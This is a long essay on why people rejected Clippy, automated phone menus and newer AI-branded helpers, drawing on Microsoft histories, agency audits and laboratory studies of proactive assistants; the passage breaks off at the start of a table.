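# Why people rejected Clippy, automated phone systems and other AI-branded products

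## What was rejected and how rejection is measured

Automated helpers are programs that stand in for a knowledgeable colleague or a company's employee, for example by explaining a command, taking a meter reading or answering a question about a bill. Many users have disliked them, worked around them or turned them off, and some makers have removed them from their products. Two older cases that come up often are Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office from 1997, and the recorded menus that answer company phones. Since 2023 companies have added language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to both office software and company phone lines. Most of these newer helpers are AI-branded products, meaning products or features that the maker presents as intelligent or as AI, whatever technique they use.

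Clippy, officially named Clippit, was the default character of the Office Assistant, a help feature that Microsoft built into Word, Excel and the other Office programs. The Office Assistant was an interface agent, which is software that acts or advises on the user's behalf inside a program, often in the shape of a character. In the older style of interface, direct manipulation, the user starts every action by clicking, dragging or typing. Gates's *Office Assistant Demonstration* (1996), a transcript of the November 1996 launch, includes examples of both proactive and reactive help. When the presenter, John Vail, typed "Dear Sam" and pressed Enter, the Assistant offered to help with the letter, which was proactive because he hadn't requested it. Vail then used reactive help, which comes only on request, by typing "How do I send this to my boss?" to bring up a list of relevant help topics.

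The Assistant was AI-branded only in the broad sense. Microsoft did not sell it as "AI", but its launch announcement described "a new animated help system" with "IntelliSense" technology and promoted Office 97 as a set of "intelligent applications" (Microsoft, 1997). Horvitz recounts in *Lumiere Project* that his group at Microsoft Research built Bayesian models, which revise the probability of each thing a user might need as the user works and types. Those models chose the help topics once a user had turned to the Assistant, while the tips that popped up unasked came from a fairly simple set of rules that the Office team added. Horvitz's group had worried that these tips would distract people, and its prototypes included a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If his account is right, the behavior people remember best used the least AI, though Horvitz had a design of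 his own to defend.

Interactive voice response (IVR) is a phone system that answers calls with recorded prompts and takes key presses or speech as input. Many phone menus contain no AI, because a menu needs only a set of recordings and a table linking each key to the next recording. Some newer systems do use AI, on the same phone numbers. For example, SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the US agency that pays public pensions, describes a chatbot on the agency's national line that answers 74 frequently asked questions.

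Critics compare the newer products to these old cases because the setting has hardly changed. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, a business software company that competes with Microsoft, called Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot "basically the new Microsoft Clippy" (Fortune, 2024). Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026) complains that Copilot now pops up uninvited in Word and Excel, as Clippy did. Microsoft has also played on the comparison. In October 2025, MacRumors' *Microsoft's Clippy Returns as Easter Egg in 'Humanist AI' Copilot Update* (2025) reported that repeated taps on Copilot's animated orb briefly turned it into the paperclip, and a Microsoft support page directs people nostalgic about Clippy to Copilot.

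All of these comparisons work only if whatever put people off Clippy is also present in the new product, and the commentators mostly take the cause for granted. TechCentral.ie, for instance, attributes Clippy's failure to interruption. That may be right, but it needs evidence, and what counts as evidence depends a good deal on what "rejection" means.

### Five meanings of rejection

The mildest form of rejection is saying that one dislikes a product, in a survey, a star rating or a joke. People can also avoid the product. *Customer service on hold*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who interviewed Americans about customer service, describes a woman who pretends not to speak English and many others who open a live chat with the company while they are still stuck in its phone menu. Users can switch a helper off, and customers can leave the company. The maker can also withdraw the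 product, as Microsoft did when it turned the Office Assistant off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

Not everyone can reject a product in all of these ways. A caller can't turn off a phone menu, and a taxpayer can't take her tax return to a rival tax office. Office 97 users could turn off the paperclip, but according to Office Watch they had to dig through options that many people never found, so a low number of switch-offs would have been weak evidence that people liked it.

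A company can withdraw a product for reasons other than users' dislike. When Microsoft (2001) explained Clippy's withdrawal, a product manager said Office XP was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful".

Suppose a man calls his electricity supplier's automated line to give a meter reading. He listens to options that don't apply to him, presses a wrong key, starts again and swears at the recording. After six minutes the system accepts his reading, and he hangs up with no thought of changing supplier. If someone asked him the next day, he would sincerely say he hated the menu. The supplier's records would show that he used the system, submitted his reading and stayed a customer.

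A product can be both heavily used and widely disliked, particularly where the alternative is a long wait on the phone. MeriTalk reports that in surveys by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, 80% of taxpayers found its chatbots unhelpful. Yet *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes an IRS official who said one of the agency's chat programs serves millions of taxpayers a year.

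### Containment and resolution

Companies commonly judge automated service by its containment rate, the share of calls or chats that end inside the automated system without reaching a person, whether or not the customer got a solution. If the man had hung up at the third recording, his supplier might still have counted the call as a success. The resolution rate is the share in which the customer's problem was solved. A company can read the containment rate from its logs, but to measure the resolution rate it has to find out what happened to the customer.

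Definitions of containment rate vary a little. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), a paper on virtual assistants, counts the conversations that a business does not hand to a human agent "for quality reasons". According to *What is Containment Rate?*, a blog post by the customer-service AI company My AskAI, the measure was first used for phone menus and later for chatbots, and it still has the flaw of counting people who gave up.

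Containment appeals to companies because it saves money. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Higgins, Widdows and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one of the most common industry measures and one directly tied to savings. The paper cites a consultancy's case study in which a containment rate of 25% was worth more than $13 million to one organization over three years. Academic researchers have written less about containment, partly because most research systems have no human agents to escalate to.

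CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* advises companies to track how many "contained" customers call back about the same issue within 48 or 72 hours. This check is easy, but it misses customers who give up for good.

Public agencies have the same trouble. The Social Security Administration reported that it served 68 million callers in fiscal year 2025, including people who dealt only with automation. About 25 million calls ended without service. In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said their issue was settled on the first contact, but the agency's Office of the Inspector General notes that callers who never speak to an employee are not offered the survey. The 87% therefore doesn't measure how well the automation worked, although automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month that year, up from about 300,000 the year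 before.

The IRS kept worse records. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, or TIGTA (2026), found that the agency had expanded its collections branch's chat program without any performance measures. One report showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although Bramwell notes that the system allows three. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service pressed the IRS to measure whether its bots resolve the taxpayer's issue. The IRS replied that it already asks users in surveys whether the bot helped. The Advocate objected that satisfaction surveys alone do not identify why an exchange went wrong.

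### Five possible causes

Five explanations are worth testing for why people reject automated helpers in any of these senses. More than one may be true of the same product.

The most obvious thing people reject is poor help. The helper gives wrong, generic or useless answers, and people would welcome a better one. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a short account from SIGCIS, a society of computing historians, lists among Clippy's faults that it recognized only a few situations and had very limited advice for them.

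Loss of control is a complaint about who starts the help and who can stop it. If this explanation is right, people would object even to good advice if it interrupted their work or they could not dismiss it. SIGCIS contrasts this kind of help with the red line that a word processor puts under a misspelled word, which also appears unrequested but does not interrupt the writer. Horvitz (1999) advised designers of interface agents to assume that users will often want to finish or refine what an agent has begun.

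People may reject automated phone systems because the company saves an employee's wages while callers spend time and effort listening to irrelevant options, repeating an account number and trying to reach a person. If this is the main cause, a quick menu that lets callers reach a person easily should provoke little anger, even though it is still a machine.

The AI label could itself put people off, in which case the same product would do worse with the label than without it. This cannot explain much about the rejection of Clippy or keypad phone menus, since Microsoft's announcement did not use the word "AI" and keypad menus are not AI. The label could still matter for products sold since 2023.

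The last possibility is that people dislike having a machine in a human role, even if it does the job as well as a person. A woman in her 70s interviewed for The Conversation's article said, "if I want to talk to a machine, I'll yell at my computer."

Few complaints are this easy to classify. Another interviewee was annoyed that a company "thinks they can do [customer service] with a robot". She may have meant that the robot was bad at it, that the company was saving money at her expense, or that a person should do the job. A third said that phone menus made her feel "managed", which could be about control or about cost, and we cannot tell which from her words alone.

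### What each kind of evidence can show

Case records, such as announcements, memoirs and support notices, show what a maker shipped and when it withdrew the product, but they are poor evidence of why users objected. The maker's explanation can also change. According to Office Watch, which is critical of Microsoft, the company claimed in 1997 that the people complaining were not typical users and in 2016 that Clippy had been ahead of its time.

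Laboratory tests can be the best way to isolate a cause, if they are designed to change one feature and hold the rest steady, but they usually involve few people, short sessions and tasks that the participants did not choose. *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI helper for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. Ten players with computer science degrees each played one level with the helper and another with a display of other players' solutions. By default, the helper gave advice every time a player drew a new link on the board. At least five of the ten minimized or abandoned it, while four found its explanations useful when they had started the exchange themselves. Players also found the answers generic and did not trust them, and the study had no separate condition in which the same helper waited for a request. The results therefore don't show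 whether players rejected the helper because of the timing of its advice, the quality, or both.

Usage records show what very large numbers of people did, but not what they wanted or whether they had a choice. Surveys can measure feelings and preferences, but people do not always act as their answers suggest, and respondents may differ from people who don't respond. The Taxpayer Advocate Service points out that the IRS's post-call survey tends to miss calls that went wrong, including those that ended in a disconnection.

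Field experiments assign a change at random within a business, so they can show its effect on real customers, but they usually test several changes together in one company. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, in August 2024. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI system that handled standardized problems, and took over when it ran into difficulty. The other workers handled every chat themselves. On chats that the AI was eligible to take, customer ratings fell substantially, while the share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days hardly changed. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, and the absence of a repeat contact does not prove that the problem was solved. Still, a company that tracked only repeat contacts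 would have seen almost no change, while ratings alone might have led it to conclude that the AI was failing to solve problems. The overall comparison does not show whether customers disliked dealing with a machine, the way it wrote to them or the late arrival of a person.

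## How Microsoft built, shipped and withdrew Clippy

Steven Sinofsky, who led the design team for Office 97, traces the Office Assistant to letters from customers. In *042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown*, a chapter of his online memoir Hardcore Software, he recalls that people often requested features that Office already had. Menus and the mouse had made commands easier to reach, but each release added more, and people could not find the ones they needed. Microsoft had tried thick printed manuals, tutorials, a tip of the day and "wizards", which lead a user through a task one step at a time. Soon users needed an overview of all this help, and many also bought books. A commenter on Hardcore Software who once worked in a large bookstore remembers selling word processors and spreadsheets below cost, because each copy led to the sale of several books on how to use it.

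Office workers who got stuck usually asked the one person nearby who had mastered the software. Sinofsky calls this person the guru, and his team set out to put an equivalent inside Office. A guru could answer a vague question phrased in the asker's own words, such as how to print sideways. A good one could also look over a colleague's shoulder and see which step had gone wrong. The team planned a technology for each skill and added an animated character to supply the guru's calming personality.

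### Microsoft Bob and the social interface

Microsoft had already sold software with characters in it. A lanky purple guide called McZee led children through Creative Writer, a word processor, and Fine Artist, a drawing program. Microsoft Bob, launched in January 1995, was for adults who had bought a home computer and weren't sure what to do with it. Bob covered Windows with a picture of a home, where users clicked on a checkbook to do their accounts or a pad of paper to write a letter. A cartoon puppy gave guidance.

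Bob sold badly. Sinofsky mostly blames technologists, who did not accept a cartoon layer on top of Windows. Salon's May 1997 article *Tough Room for the 'Toons* adds that users could not turn Bob's characters off. Sinofsky told the magazine that people's wish to escape was one of the most important things Microsoft learned from Bob. His team dropped the cartoon home, kept the character and let users turn it off.

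The case for keeping a character came from two Stanford researchers, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves. Their book *The Media Equation* argued that people treat computers and televisions much as they treat real people and places. On this view, people fear computers partly because they believe the machines are cleverer than they are, so using one feels like dealing with a very smart and impatient person. Karen Fries, who co-led the work on Bob, wrote a 1994 paper with Nass and Reeves, who later advised the Office team.

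Microsoft read more into Nass and Reeves's finding than it supported. Sinofsky told Salon in 1997 that "people want to treat a computer like other people", but the evidence showed only that people do react to computers socially. A former colleague who commented on Hardcore Software wrote that Nass and Reeves never really argued for or against a social interface. If anything, their theory suggests a risk, because a person who reacts to a paperclip as a social being can also find it rude. Some users did, and "rude" was one of the words that Salon collected from online complaints. One man wrote that the paperclip had begun to look "snide, sinister and perverted".

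Bill Gates objected to the Assistant before it reached customers. According to Hardcore Software, he called the character "the clown" and liked to act out a user making a chart who has to keep clicking "next" on the clown until he just wants it out of the way. The team replied that the Assistant took no more clicks than the existing method. Gates was complaining that the character stood between the user and the work, even though the help in the demonstration was correct. The project went ahead, and the programmers named the feature's code "tfc" after his phrase.

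### The Lumière prototype

Eric Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research specialized in software that monitored what users were doing. The group started its Lumière project in 1993 and showed the Office division a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program in January 1994. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), first published in 1998, describes the project most fully.

They began with Wizard of Oz studies, experiments in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. People with different levels of skill worked through a set of spreadsheet tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would follow what they did and occasionally guess how to help. An Excel expert in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed the advice, which appeared on a second monitor next to the user. The experts did not know the tasks and had to work them out from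 mouse movements and typing, as a program would.

The experts managed it, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure what the user was trying to do, and sometimes understood only after a period of confusion. Their wrong guesses misled users, who read the advice carefully even though they knew the system was experimental. When the advice was wrong, users often tried the features it mentioned, and the expert would conclude that the guess had been right and send more advice in the same direction. With practice, the experts offered advice less often, broke it into small steps and began it with conditions such as "if you are trying to do x".

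This evidence is among the most useful in the Clippy record because it predates Clippy. The helpers were human experts and there was no cartoon, yet their unrequested advice still led people away from their work. A cleverer program might have had the same problem.

The group used the recordings to list signs that a user might need help. Some users searched, opening one menu after another or clicking on parts of the screen that did nothing. Others stopped suddenly after a burst of activity, undid what they had just done, or closed a dialog box as soon as they opened it. The list also included doing something the long way when a shortcut existed. The content of the document could also provide evidence, but the first systems made little use of it.

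Excel could report only small events, such as the opening of a menu, and even for those the researchers needed its developers to build a special version. The researchers then wrote a language for combining small events into meaningful ones. It had commands to count how often an event occurred within a given time, check whether several events had happened in a particular order, and detect that the user had done nothing for some number of seconds. With these the researchers could define observations that they called "menu surfing", "mouse meandering" and "menu jitter". The system could also lengthen or shorten its time limits to suit a slow or a fast worker.

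The observations went into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by arrows that carry probabilities. Experts estimated these probabilities, judging, for example, how likely a user is to pause when she would welcome help and when she would not. The network also allowed for other explanations for a pause, since something unrelated to the task could have distracted the user. Older evidence counted for less, and for some observations the experts set a "likelihood half-life", measured in the number of actions the user had taken since.

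The network estimated the probability of each of about 40 problems that an Excel user might have. If the user typed a question, the system recognized around 600 terms and combined what they suggested with what it had inferred from the user's actions. The network also estimated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. The two estimates have to be separate because a user's actions can make it fairly certain that she is making a chart without giving any reason to think she wants advice about it.

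An example with invented numbers shows how the second probability works. Suppose a user would welcome help at 100 out of every 1,000 moments, and searches several menus and then pauses at 60% of those moments and at 10% of the other 900. The program will see this pattern 150 times, and the user will want help on 60 of those occasions, or 40%. Most offers that followed the pattern would therefore be unwelcome, even though the pattern is six times as likely when help is welcome, because there are far more moments when the user doesn't want help.

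Users of the prototype chose how high the probability had to be before it offered help. They set this threshold with a "bother me less" slider, which the group called a volume control. In the example, a user with a threshold of 30% would get an offer and one with a threshold of 50% would not. The group also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing the benefits of an interruption against its drawbacks.

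When the probability passed the threshold, a small window appeared with the suggested help, and the user could keep typing while it was open. If the user ignored it, as Horvitz describes, the window changed its title to "Sorry for the Bother..." and disappeared. The system did not repeat the offer until its best guesses had changed. The prototype also kept a lasting record of the tasks the user had completed and the help topics she had read, and it could recommend reading at the end of a session.

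Horvitz believes these designs showed promise for keeping disruption low. That is plausible, but the 1998 paper gives no results from users who worked with the finished prototype and its unrequested offers.

### What the shipped Assistant left out

The product that reached customers in January 1997 kept the part of Lumière that answered requests. In a 2005 Microsoft blog post, *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky wrote that if a user clicked Print, canceled, clicked Print again and then turned to the Assistant, it would suggest help with printing. The Assistant also accepted questions in ordinary language at a time when most searches needed an exact match. A user could ask how to send Christmas cards to all her contacts, and it would point her to "mail merge", a term she probably wouldn't have thought of herself. Sinofsky remembers that a woman he helped with this question at the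 taping of a television interview was amazed.

In the 1998 paper, Horvitz and colleagues list what the product lacked by comparison with their prototype:

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of user goals in each program |
| User's skill | A lasting profile, which adjusted the estimates to the user's competence | No lasting profile and no reasoning about competence |
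| User's actions | Combinations and sequences over time | A small set of simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Words and recent actions together | Words alone |
| Timing of unrequested help | Estimated probability against a threshold that the user set | No use of the estimated probability |

They do not explain why the Office team made these choices. In a comment on Hardcore Software, one of Sinofsky's former colleagues writes that "relatively speaking, Clippy was dumb as a post," and points to how little data the Assistant had to work with and how little memory many PCs had.

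The Office team instead used its simple rules for unrequested help. Some of the tips were unrelated to what the user was doing. After talking to Horvitz in 1997, Salon described the periodic tips as "essentially randomly generated". A former member of the team remembers that an early version combined two random phrases and produced advice not to run with scissors.

The most famous rule responded to what the user typed, offering help with a letter after "Dear" and a name. In Hardcore Software, Sinofsky calls this "really *the* mistake". He explains that it had seemed harmless because Word already showed the same tip in a yellow bar in the same situation. But the offer came at the simplest and most obvious moment, when the user had just shown that she knew how to start a letter. Users who accepted it got an "incredibly complicated" wizard full of options that hardly anyone used.

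The best-known example of Clippy's bad timing was also an example of bad help, so we can't tell from users' anger which mattered more. The yellow bar made the same offer at the same moment, and nobody seems to remember it. The bar had no character and was also easier to ignore than the Assistant, so either difference could be the reason.

Even people who never wrote a letter would have had the character on the screen all day. The team used it to deliver Office's routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file. It also blinked and smiled while the user worked, and might perk up when the typing stopped.

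### Horvitz's account against Sinofsky's

In 1997 Horvitz and Sinofsky both stressed to Salon that the complaints came mostly from an immature product, and Horvitz called the Assistant "very much a first pass". Their accounts later differed. Sinofsky recalls, still with some hurt, that the researcher behind the Bayesian technology told The Economist a few years later that the Assistant had failed because Office did not use enough of that technology. Sinofsky himself thinks that deciding when the Assistant should offer help was the hardest part to deliver, and that the AI approach "proved inadequate at the time". He writes that Office had too many commands and that there were too many decisions to make at any given moment.

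Horvitz has better evidence than Sinofsky about what was in the product. He and his colleagues published their list about a year after the launch, while they were still working with the Office division and had reasons to stay on good terms with it. The list is specific, and Sinofsky does not dispute any item on it. The method that used probability to decide when to offer help was not in Office 97, so the public never had a chance to reject it.

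Sinofsky may still be right that the method would have failed. The prototype covered about 40 problems in one program, while the Office team wanted to cover thousands in each of several programs. Even the human experts in the Wizard of Oz studies found it hard to guess what users needed. The Office team may have tried the method internally and given it up, which would explain the word "proved", but Sinofsky describes no such test.

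Reporters at the time did not draw this distinction. In a Reuters story from April 2001, *Microsoft's 'Clippy' to pitch in for new Office*, Hillis wrote that Clippy was based on complex algorithms from Microsoft's research arm that inferred what a user was doing and suggested ways to simplify it. A reader would naturally have concluded that the AI was what kept interrupting people about their letters.

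### Tests before the launch

Sinofsky recalls that from early 1994 the Microsoft team tested the Assistant in its most intensive usability research up to then, with staff flying to Japan and Europe to repeat tests. They varied how big the character was, how much noise it made and how often it appeared. Sam Hobson, the lead program manager, took boards covered in candidate characters to shopping malls around the world. According to Hardcore Software, people in the tests reacted with surprise, and praised the Assistant more often than anyone would now believe. Sinofsky admits it is a cliché to say that a failed feature did well in early testing, but insists that the Assistant did.

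Roz Ho, another Microsoft executive of the period, gives a different account in a documentary about women in programming, quoted in *Even Early Focus Groups Hated Clippy* (2015), an article in The Atlantic. She said the focus group results "came back kind of negative" and that most of the women thought the characters were too male and were leering at them. She went through the results with 11 or 12 men, who couldn't see what the women meant. According to Ho, the men were willing to throw out research that had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Office shipped with ten male assistants and two female ones.

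Kevan Atteberry, who drew the paperclip, gives a third version. A history of the character posted by Saraswati Art Gallery and Store (2025) quotes him as saying that focus groups found Clippy the most trustworthy, engaging and endearing of about 250 candidates.

These accounts may all be true. Microsoft ran many tests, and the team may remember mainly the encouraging ones. Atteberry describes a contest between characters, and Clippy could have won it even among people who wanted no character at all. Ho is talking about women, whose opinions an average could hide if most of the participants were men. All three had a stake in the story, and none of them gives scores or the number of participants. I give more weight to Ho's account of the meeting than to a general memory of praise because she describes a particular objection and how her colleagues answered it, though she too was speaking almost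 twenty years later.

Even honest tests with favorable results could have missed the problem, because a visitor to a test laboratory or a shopping mall sees a character for the first time. Chris Pratley, a Microsoft manager quoted in the Atlantic article, described Clippy as "optimized for first use", meaning that it was amusing at first and frustrating afterwards. An office worker in 1997 saw the same few animations and got the same offer every time she began a letter.

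Technical people disliked the Assistant before it shipped. When the team demonstrated it to them, some wanted to turn it off at once, and others said it wasn't for them but might suit less technical users. Sinofsky came to see the polite second answer as a warning, because others asked these people for advice about software. The team added settings that let users turn the Assistant off, which he calls a very difficult decision.

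### Users who hated it and users who kept the cat

Complaints started within months, and those Salon gathered in May 1997 were mostly about the character's manner: "too cutesy", "pesky", "abysmally cheerful". One user said that by the time she clicked the Help button she was already annoyed, because she couldn't work out how to do something, and the "winking, grinning, boinking thing" felt like a slap in the face. She had asked for help, so her complaint does not fit the usual explanation of Clippy's failure, which is that users couldn't control when it appeared.

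Sinofsky replied that online complaints were the least representative evidence Microsoft had. He said feedback on the Assistant had been overwhelmingly positive and several corporations were upgrading because of it. He had a product to sell, but he was right that people who complain online are not a representative sample. *Microsoft tool "Clippy" gets pink slip* (Luening, 2001) quotes emails that readers sent to a technology news site in 2001, which have the same weakness. An engineer wrote that nobody in his office, from the receptionist to the chief executive, used "the blasted paper clip". Another man switched it off in every Office program each time he installed the software.

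Some people liked Clippy. In *i'm the guy who loves clippy*, Dash (1999) said he did, as if confessing a secret, and complained about the loud computer users who wanted Microsoft to stop making things prettier. Sinofsky wrote in a 2005 blog post that Microsoft still got letters from people who loved "the little guy", which he could not explain. Microsoft's *Attention all humorless technaheads* (2016) reproduces a March 2015 message, written largely in capitals, from someone furious that Office no longer had the cat.

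In a comment on Hardcore Software, a former colleague of Sinofsky's describes visiting an investment bank in San Francisco before Microsoft planned Office 2000. The bank's head of computing, who had a corner office, was irate about Clippy because he saw no use for it and it needed more powerful, more expensive PCs. The support staff, who worked in cubicles, all had the Assistant on their screens and had changed the paperclip to the cat, the dolphin or the robot. They told the visitor that it made their computers friendlier and more fun to use.

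If the story is accurate, the head of computing disliked the characters because he was paying for something that other people enjoyed, not because of interruptions or a machine acting like a person. The staff had also chosen their characters, which may have mattered as much as having one. But the story comes from one visit to one office, and its details are shaky. Sinofsky writes that Microsoft included the dolphin only in the Japanese version of Office, so either he or the person who told the story has misremembered, or people in San Francisco got a dolphin some other way.

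Pratley is the only insider who estimates how opinion divided. Kennedy (2004), in *Clippy and User Experience*, quotes him as writing that about half of people liked the Assistant, which was "not good enough" when a significant part of the other half felt strongly negative about it. Pratley gives no source for the number. His reasoning is sound even if the number is rough, because a company that sells one package to everyone has to consider how strongly people dislike a feature as well as how many do. He also mentions faults that sometimes made the Assistant come back after a user had turned it off. Microsoft did not fully fix them until Office XP in 2001, so for four years some users could not turn it off permanently.

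### The withdrawal

On April 11, 2001, Microsoft announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, which went on sale on May 31. Users could turn Clippy back on.

Microsoft turned the announcement into an advertisement. Its website officeclippy.com carried a mock layoff notice and Clippy's résumé. Visitors could listen to a blues song and watch cartoons in which Clippy was played by Gilbert Gottfried, a comedian famous for his grating voice. In one, an office worker shouts that only Microsoft Bob has been more annoying. Microsoft also planned a game in which people could shoot staples and rubber bands at Clippy. The site was part of a $30 million campaign for Office XP, according to Luening, and Computerwoche's *Microsoft turns 35* says it drew about 22 million page views. InternetNews' *Gates In Big Apple to Unveil Microsoft's Office XP* reported that an actor dressed as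 the paperclip delivered a copy of Office XP to Jeff Bezos, the head of Amazon, at the launch event in New York.

All this was partly an official admission that people hated Clippy. Lisa Gurry, the product manager who had called Clippy unnecessary, told Luening the same week that the change was "definitely in response to user feedback". But Microsoft also needed a reason for people to pay for a new version of Office when, as analysts pointed out, many of them used only a few features of the old one. Getting rid of an annoying paperclip was a good reason, so Microsoft stood to gain from making the dislike look universal. WNYC's radio program *Mr. Clippy* (2001) played two recordings from Microsoft's site, one of a woman asking how to turn off "that moronic paper clip" and one of a man threatening to quit his job over it.

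Several people have since taken credit for removing Clippy. The journalist James Fallows campaigned against the feature while working at Microsoft for about six months in 1999. Orr's *clippy," Clipped* quotes his half-joking claim that he changed the world, because Clippy was on by default before he arrived and off by default afterwards. Office Watch's *Microsoft revises Clippy history* reports, with some scorn, that Julie Larson-Green, a senior Office executive, said in 2016 that she was the one who removed it. A former member of the Office team writes in a comment on Sinofsky's chapter that he feels sad to have helped add Clippy and later helped remove it.

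Big companies make such decisions over many meetings, so these people may all have played a part. Participants are good witnesses to what they built and argued about, especially when they admit something unflattering, as Sinofsky does about the letter tip, but they are less reliable on who decided and when. The web page for *Clippy*, a talk by Sinofsky and Chen (2019), dates the retirement to April 2011, ten years late. The people who made the Assistant also had little more evidence of why millions of strangers disliked it than anyone else who read the complaints.

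The many jokes about Clippy may also have shaped their memories. Sinofsky remembers watching alone in a hotel room as the late-night host Conan O'Brien mocked Clippy on television. Students at recruiting events teased him about Clippy for years, until one season, perhaps 2002 or 2003, when they began telling him that they missed the dog. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019), a study of memes about Clippy, proposes that people now use him to criticize today's digital assistants. If so, what people say about Clippy today is partly about Siri and Alexa, and it would be unwise to use it as evidence of what office workers felt in 1997.

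The Assistant stayed in Office for years after its farewell. A column in Microsoft (2011), the company's magazine for programmers, pointed out that all the cheering had been about "the default state of a single checkbox", and that few users ever change a default. So before 2001 many people who disliked Clippy probably left it on, and afterwards many who might have liked it probably never saw it.

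Microsoft removed the Assistant in Office 2007, when it replaced the menus and toolbars with a new design. In a comment quoted in Gizmodo's *Clippy R.I.P*, Jensen Harris, a manager on the Office team, explained that the designers wanted only one way to reach each feature. He also said that a character that explained cryptic menus had no purpose once those menus were gone. By then the Assistant had been off by default for more than five years, so its removal is weak evidence of how users felt. The new design was another attempt to solve the problem in the customers' letters, this time by making features easier to find without a guru.

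## Laboratory tests of what made Clippy annoying

When researchers began testing animated assistants in the laboratory, there were already two rival explanations of Clippy's failure. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought interface agents were a bad idea in general and preferred direct manipulation. If he was right, Clippy would have failed even with better advice. According to *Anthropomorphic Agents as a UI Paradigm* (Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao, 2002), critics like him argued that agents mislead users, make them anxious, reduce their control and spoil their sense of accomplishment.

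The journalist Virginia Postrel made a popular version of this argument in *feature creature*. She thought it was a mistake to blame the cartoon. She wrote that Word drove people crazy because it "presumes to know what they want to do". Her example was a user who types "A." and finds that Word has turned the document into an outline.

The other view is that the idea was sound but Microsoft's help was bad. Some evidence for this comes from COACH, a program from the early 1990s that watched people learning the programming language Lisp and volunteered advice. Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko report in *Be Quiet?* (2003) that learners who got the unrequested advice wrote five times as many functions as those who didn't.

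Catrambone and his colleagues asked 36 students who knew Clippy what they thought of it, and 30 had a negative impression. Their most common reason was that it popped up with irrelevant advice. We can't tell from this complaint whether they were annoyed by their lack of control over the interruptions or by the quality of the advice. To separate the two, researchers need to test an assistant that interrupts people but gives good advice.

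### A competent assistant that interrupts

Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, simulated a talking assistant using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden experimenter controls the system. In their first experiment, 39 students did two tasks with the assistant. In one, it answered questions about a text editor's commands. In the other, it criticized, without being asked, the student's list of things a friend should pack for a trip abroad. The students found the assistant more intrusive and less worthwhile in the packing task. But the researchers acknowledged that the tasks differed in much more than who started the conversation.

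That experiment also varied the assistant's appearance. Some students saw an animated face, others a stiff face that moved only its mouth, and others a light bulb. Appearance had no significant effect on any rating, including how annoying the assistant was. Each group had only 10 to 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The second experiment, in *Be Quiet?*, is the most direct test of the two explanations. Forty-nine students used a custom-built text editor with no menus or mouse support, so every operation required a combination of keys. After a short training video, each student made 25 marked changes to a document. One group had a paper manual. A second had a reactive assistant, a woman's face in the corner of the screen that answered spoken questions in a synthesized voice. The third had a proactive assistant, which answered questions and also made suggestions.

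The hidden experimenter followed strict rules about suggestions. If a student was doing something the slow way, such as moving through a sentence one character at a time, the assistant named the faster command. It could also name the next command when that was obvious, such as paste after a student had copied some text. It suggested each of the five eligible commands at most once, and never one that the student had already used or asked about.

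Although the assistants had human intelligence behind them, students who used them were no faster than students who used a printed manual of a few pages. The students took 874 seconds on average with the proactive assistant, 869 with the reactive one and 805 with the manual. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in how many commands the students remembered afterwards.

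Students rated their agreement with statements about the assistant on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). Both groups tended to disagree that it was intrusive, with averages of 6.7 in the proactive group and 7.1 in the reactive group. They also tended to disagree that it was annoying, with both groups averaging 6.5. The suggestions made no detectable difference to either rating. The proactive group strongly agreed that the suggestions had come at the right time, with an average of 1.7.

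In interviews, 12 of the 15 students in the proactive group reacted favorably to the unrequested advice. One of the other three complained that the assistant "didn't do enough". When asked, only four of the 18 students in the reactive group, who had received no such advice, said they would have liked some.

The experimenters had assigned the students to groups at random, so the two groups probably started with similar opinions. But one group had tried a good proactive assistant, while the other had to imagine one. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the second group was imagining Clippy. All 33 students who had worked with an assistant knew the paperclip, and their opinions of it were "decidedly negative". One said, "It's like a stalker." If Xiao and colleagues were right, people who say they don't want unrequested help may be reporting their experience of bad help. Politeness could also explain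 some of the gap, since the proactive group was talking to an experimenter about the experimenter's own system.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that unrequested suggestions are not a problem in themselves. Their result counts against the strongest version of Shneiderman's view, that people resent any program that takes the initiative. But it doesn't show that Clippy needed only better advice, because the assistant they tested also improved on Clippy in other ways. It did not repeat itself or explain things the student already knew. It also spoke, so a student could ignore it and keep typing, whereas one student complained that with Clippy "you've got to stop what you're doing and click on it".

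### Wrong answers and irrelevant suggestions

In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) gave 51 students a similar editor with 30 commands. Every student had an assistant that answered questions and made suggestions, but its competence varied between five groups. The students rated the usefulness of the answers and of the suggestions separately, from 1 to 7 (most useful).

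| Group | Wrong answers | Irrelevant suggestions | Rating of answers | Rating of suggestions | Average command keystrokes |
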